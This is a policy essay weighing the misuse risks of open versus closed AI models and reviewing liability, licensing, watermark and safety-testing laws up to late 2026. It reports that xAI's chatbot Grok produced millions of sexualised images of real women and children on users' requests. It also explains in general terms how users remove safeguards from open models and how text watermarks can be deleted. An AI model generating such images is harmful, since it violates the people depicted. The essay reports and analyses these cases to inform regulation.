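The first half of this argument is well supported. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of attackers misusing existing language models, including to write phishing messages. But the argument about malicious software covers only part of the problem. An email that persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice needs no malicious software, and how well it is written may matter a great deal. Tse and colleagues include phishing among the frauds that unlabelled output makes harder to detect, but again without a study comparing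 the output of open models with that of closed models or with emails written by people.

The brief was less definite about voice cloning. Fraudsters had used AI to imitate a victim's friends or relatives from a few seconds of recorded speech. Bommasani and colleagues said it was unclear whether these scams worked better or on a larger scale than traditional ones, of which Americans already reported tens of thousands a year. They did not identify a point where the scams could best be stopped, but they said closed services had one advantage, because a company can require a credit card and trace a recording back to the customer who made it.

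In the case of the fake Biden robocalls mentioned above, the company acted against its customer only after the recording was made. Measuring the marginal risk would require comparing the success rates or total losses of scams that use open voice tools, closed voice tools and no voice tools, and the brief had no such figures.

### Sexual imagery

Bommasani and colleagues treated sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, as the exception. Open image generators had made both kinds substantially easier to produce, and people were already using them to do so. The bottleneck argument is also weaker here. A laboratory or an email filter may stop other misuse before anyone is hurt, but a sexual image of a real person is harmful as soon as it exists, and later defences can only limit its spread.

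"Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" says that the safeguards of closed models are relatively more effective against this kind of misuse, and that monitoring would deter users. It leaves open whether governments should act on models or further downstream, on social networks and sites such as CivitAI, where people share image models. It also notes that rules based on computing power would miss image models, which take far less of it to train.

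The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to assess child sexual abuse material, has the most careful figures on such material made with AI. It recorded 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026), 14% more than in 2024 (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total counts each video once, video accounts for the whole increase, and still images fell by about a third. Sixty-five per cent of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos not made with AI. AI material is still a small share of what the IWF handles, but the charity cannot see what people make and exchange privately.

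American figures are larger and easier to misread. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning public material it planned to use for training, and later found that 99.6% of its matches were false positives. Only about 7,000 of that year's reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. The public misunderstood the scale of the problem for months. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society blamed the reporting form, which used a single checkbox for both old images in training data and newly generated ones.

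Children are also reporting more apparently faked sexual images of themselves. According to CADE, British under-18s submitted 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made without AI.

The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders" because they run privately and without moderation. Casper and colleagues likewise describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images of children, though they rely partly on the IWF's earlier work. On some dark web forums, offenders advise against cloud services, or ban members who use them, for fear that a company could trace users. The brief had expected monitoring to have this deterrent effect.

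A closed tool failed badly on the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress or sexualise photographs of real women and children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of three million sexualised images of women and children. These totals are not comparable with the IWF's, which count only images that analysts have assessed as showing child sexual abuse.

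Grok's users did not need to find, install or adapt a model, and the chatbot published its images on a large social network. The brief had suggested stopping such images on social networks, but in this case the network itself provided the image generator. Closed models therefore have an advantage only if the companies that run them choose to use it.

The company could still change course, however. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. No regulator can get the same result for an open image model that people have already downloaded. Britain has instead pursued specialised versions, and IWF reported in March 2026 that a bill before Parliament would make it a crime to make, possess or supply a model designed to generate child abuse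 images. Such a law would not restrict general-purpose open models, but to enforce it police would have to find files that run offline and that users share privately.

### Which verdicts have held

| Misuse | Choke point or defence in the brief | Verdict by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Online platforms | Untested by the comparisons the brief called for |
| Biological risk | Screening of buyers of genetic sequences | Broadly held for the models of mid-2025, but these tests do not cover newer open models |
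| Cybersecurity | Defenders' use of the same models | Weakened: both sides have gained, and the net effect is unknown |
| Spear-phishing | Email filters, browsers and operating systems | Plausible for malicious software, untested for persuasion alone |
| Voice cloning | None | Still unsettled |
| Sexual imagery | Possibly social networks and model-sharing sites | Held as the exception, but closed tools proved less reliable than the brief suggested |

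The bottleneck argument is likely to fail when the bottleneck is work that models can learn to do. Biology and cybersecurity, where there is the most new evidence, illustrate the difference. The obstacle in biology was manual work, which a language model can describe but not do. In cybersecurity it was skilled work on a computer, and models have learned to do more of that themselves.

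## How licensing, liability and provenance rules affect open developers

The brief's second argument concerns laws that burden open developers most without mentioning them. Suppose a law requires every developer to cut off any customer who uses its model for fraud. A company that runs a closed model can comply by closing the customer's account, but a company that has published its weights can't cut off someone who has already downloaded them.

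Rules also affect developers unevenly because some have less money to comply. Bommasani and colleagues noted that open developers are more likely to be short of money, since the largest AI companies mostly keep their models closed. A $1 million audit would take 10% of a $10 million budget but only 0.1% of a $1 billion budget. Lawmakers can solve this problem by exempting small developers, but developers of any size lose control of the models they release openly, and even Meta can't recall Llama 2.

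If open release adds serious risk, a rule that burdens open developers more than others may be working as intended. Bommasani and colleagues objected to rules that weigh on open developers "without meaningfully reducing risk", so their second argument depends partly on their first.

### Licensing

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government permission to build or release a model. "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" lists licensing among the proposals likely to harm open developers disproportionately. It explains how liability and provenance rules would do this, but not how licensing would. The likely reason is that a regulator might attach conditions, such as monitoring users or withdrawing the model on request, that nobody can meet once the weights are public.

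Their argument is that rules based on computing power would miss image generators. This is a good objection to licensing as a remedy for sexual imagery, but it has little force for cyberattacks, where the most capable models are large. Licensing also has an advantage over later penalties, because the regulator decides before release, when it can still stop an open model.

### Liability for what users do

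In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, published an outline for a "U.S. AI Act". They proposed an independent body to license advanced models, and wanted both that body and private plaintiffs to be able to hold companies liable when their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm. Bommasani and colleagues used the outline as their example of downstream liability, and warned that such liability could chill open release. The outline did not settle what a developer would owe for harm done with a copy that somebody else had modified, the question that matters most to open developers.

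"Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" notes that some closed developers, by contrast, already protect their customers against copyright claims. Microsoft and Google had made such promises by late 2023, though Microsoft's applied only to customers who left its filters on, a condition an open developer can't enforce. The comparison is limited because these promises protect paying customers from copyright owners and don't compensate the victims of a customer's crime. A closed developer might also struggle to pay for the damage from a cyberattack it failed to notice.

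There is a serious case for holding developers liable when their open models are misused. A developer that publishes weights knows that some people will remove the safeguards. The victims have no say in the release, and they may never find the criminal, or may find one who can't pay. Without liability, the developer gains reputation and business from a popular model while strangers bear the losses. The developer also can't limit the damage after release, so it has more reason to take care beforehand. On this view, lack of control is a poor excuse because the developer chose to give it up.

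The best reply is that open developers also give away most of the benefits. An example with invented figures shows why this matters:

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from open release | 2 | 2 |
| Users' gain | 20 | 3 |
| Expected harm to other people | 5 | 20 |
| Net effect on society | +17 | −15 |

With no liability, the developer releases both models, including the harmful one. If it is liable for all the harm, it releases neither, because its own gain of $2 million is less than it would owe for either model. Society then loses a model worth $17 million. A closed developer that could charge its users $10 million for Model A would still offer it and pay for the harm. Full liability therefore discourages some worthwhile open releases, even when developers pay no more than the harm they cause.

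Negligence rules would expose open developers to far less liability than a rule that made them pay for everything their users do. Under negligence rules, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Courts also generally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which applies the idea of marginal risk to a single case. Someone who lost money to a fraudulent email, for example, would find it hard to show that the fraudster could not have written it by hand.

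### Watermarks

Bommasani and colleagues counted five government initiatives in 2023 that emphasised content provenance, from the United States, Canada, China and the G7. They warned that open developers might be technically unable to meet a duty to ensure provenance, because text watermarks failed when the model was changed and worked only if users followed certain steps.

In one common watermarking method, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to choose half of the vocabulary before each word, and nudges the model towards those words. A 200-word passage by a human would contain about 100 of the chosen words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, so anyone with the key can be almost sure that a machine wrote it. But the nudge comes from the software, not the weights, so a person who runs the model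 privately can delete it. A developer can instead train the preference into the weights, but further training can weaken it until the count falls to, say, 104, which is within the range expected by chance.

A law can require marks on AI output without requiring them to survive every attack, because marks that are on by default would still identify output from people who don't bother to remove them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act takes this approach by requiring providers of generative systems, including open-source ones, to mark their output in machine-readable form as far as technically feasible.

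California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the function that marks output as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. An open developer could comply by writing and revoking such a licence, although standard open-source licences don't allow these conditions. Revocation would not disable the altered copy, however, so a determined forger could keep using it.

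Bommasani and colleagues preferred efforts to track trustworthy content, because only people acting in good faith have to take part. For example, a news agency might sign its photographs. But an unsigned photograph proves nothing until most honest photographers sign theirs.

### Liability for open training data

Some developers publish their training data along with the weights. Bommasani and colleagues argued that this exposes them to lawsuits, and gave the example of Stability AI, which artists had sued over its use of the public LAION image datasets. A developer that had used the same images without disclosing it would face less risk, so developers had a legal incentive to keep their training data secret.

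Later cases show that keeping training data secret gives developers limited protection. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) traces that settlement to a library of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded. Neither company publishes its training data, but the authors' original complaint relied on Anthropic's acknowledged use of the Pile, a public dataset, and the larger library became known only after the case began. Disclosure does seem to make it easier to start a lawsuit, as the brief's argument implies, but a closed developer agreed to the largest settlement.

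Bommasani and colleagues suggested that requiring all developers to disclose their training data might help address secrecy in some cases. The AI Act now requires providers of both open and closed general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary gives plaintiffs less to search than a full dataset does, so developers that publish everything remain more exposed to lawsuits.

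### "A de facto ban"

The brief "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" says that liability "could chill" open development, that provenance duties "may be technically infeasible", and that the two together "may suppress" open models. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, by the same authors, is less cautious and states as fact that provenance requirements and downstream liability for open developers "would lead to a de facto ban".

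Liability and watermarking rules would prevent or strongly deter open release only in their harshest versions, so their effect depends on what legislators write. Nobody could lawfully publish weights under a rule that required watermarks to survive any modification, and few companies would publish them if they had to pay damages for every crime committed with a modified copy. A duty to take reasonable care, or to add watermarks where feasible, would still allow open release.

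### SB 1047 and the AI Act

The first big test was California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. Its final version initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

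Amendments had addressed several of open developers' complaints. The duty to shut down applied only to copies the developer controlled, so nobody had to recall published weights. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would take on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This protected start-ups but left the original developer responsible for cheaper modifications, such as removing safeguards. The developer of a very large open model would therefore have had to consider, before release, what the model could do without its safeguards.

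Few open developers were near these thresholds. Llama 2 cost far less than $100 million to train, and Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, well below the limit. The bill would not have banned the open models available at the time, though it might have deterred larger open releases in future.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues had made a similar point about image generators.

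The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, normally requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers are exempt from both requirements if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Llama 2 would probably not qualify, because its licence excludes the largest companies. Providers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

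The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 is above this threshold, although it was below California's. Providers of such models must test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open developers can test their models as well as anyone. Reducing risks is harder when users can undo the safeguards, and protecting weights from theft makes little sense when anyone may download them. The Act contains a milder form of the problem that Bommasani and colleagues described, but has not amounted to a ban.

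### California after the veto

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with Bommasani as a lead writer. The group recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models have legal protection, and that California set up a system for reporting harmful incidents. It advised against using computing power as the only threshold for most purposes. It judged that the evidence of models contributing to biological and other weapons risks had grown, whereas the brief had described such evidence as weak.

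A developer can take most of these measures without controlling its users. For example, it can publish its test results whether or not it publishes its weights. An open developer will, however, hear about fewer incidents.

SB 53, which California passed that autumn, follows the same approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature had traded away safety and liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. These cuts removed the kind of rule that most worried open developers, but they also benefited closed developers.

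### Washington in 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley had also turned towards testing by 2025. Their new bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, had the stated purpose of giving Congress empirical data on which to base regulation, much as the brief had wanted. But according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have required any developer above a computing threshold to submit its models for government testing before putting them on the market.

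Open models became a political dispute of their own in July 2026, when the Trump administration was debating how to respond to rapidly improving open models from China. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open weights to the open-source software that underlies most of the internet. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe". Some had a direct commercial interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

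Google and OpenAI signed a few days late. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it had a commercial interest too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a statement that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He asked for limits on the supply of powerful chips to authoritarian governments, an end to "industrial-scale distillation" (training a model on the output of a stronger one), and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years, and he wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

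Masnick thought Amodei's conditions would ban everything that makes open models good. He objected mainly to the demand on distillation, which he considered a form of learning, not theft. He did not show that testing would have the same effect.

Testing can burden open models more than closed ones. Suppose an open model and a closed model are equally capable, and both would help an attacker if they had no safeguards. An examiner might pass the closed model because its filters block dangerous requests. The examiner should test the open model without filters, since users can remove them, and might fail it. This uneven burden reflects a real difference in risk if the closed model's filters work. If attackers regularly get past them, the examiner should mark the closed model down too. A fair test would measure what attackers can obtain from each model in practice.

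The White House reportedly took the opposite approach. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said its voluntary framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models would not apply to open ones. The framework would focus on the best American products, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the report is right, closed developers would carry a heavier burden than open ones. This is defensible while open models are less capable, but an exemption based on openness would still apply if an open model caught up. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem.

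Two stricter proposals followed in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime, in which an advanced model needs approval before release and independent organisations check it. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

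Rules that require approval before release can still allow open models, depending largely on the standard regulators apply. A moderately capable open model can pass if regulators assess what it can do after someone removes its safeguards, but no open model can meet a requirement that its developer monitor users or withdraw it later.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues were worried instead about liability for what users do. SAFE's rule fits closed developers well, since a company that runs an AI agent can monitor and stop it. With an open model, someone else may have altered the agent and given it its task, and a court would have to decide whose mistake caused the harm. Open developers would face much less legal risk if the final text made whoever modifies or runs a model responsible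 for what they change.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs described a targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. An order to stop an open model would be fully effective only before its release. Hashim and colleagues expect this power to take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Until the tests begin, officials would have less evidence for stopping an open release in time.

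A third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The July version, explained in her office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later substantial modification. A small company that substantially modified a very large open model might therefore have become a "frontier developer" itself. The bill based its higher tiers on how much a developer had spent on AI over the previous three years, which protected small companies from the costs meant for large ones but left unclear how much responsibility they would take on by modifying someone else's model.
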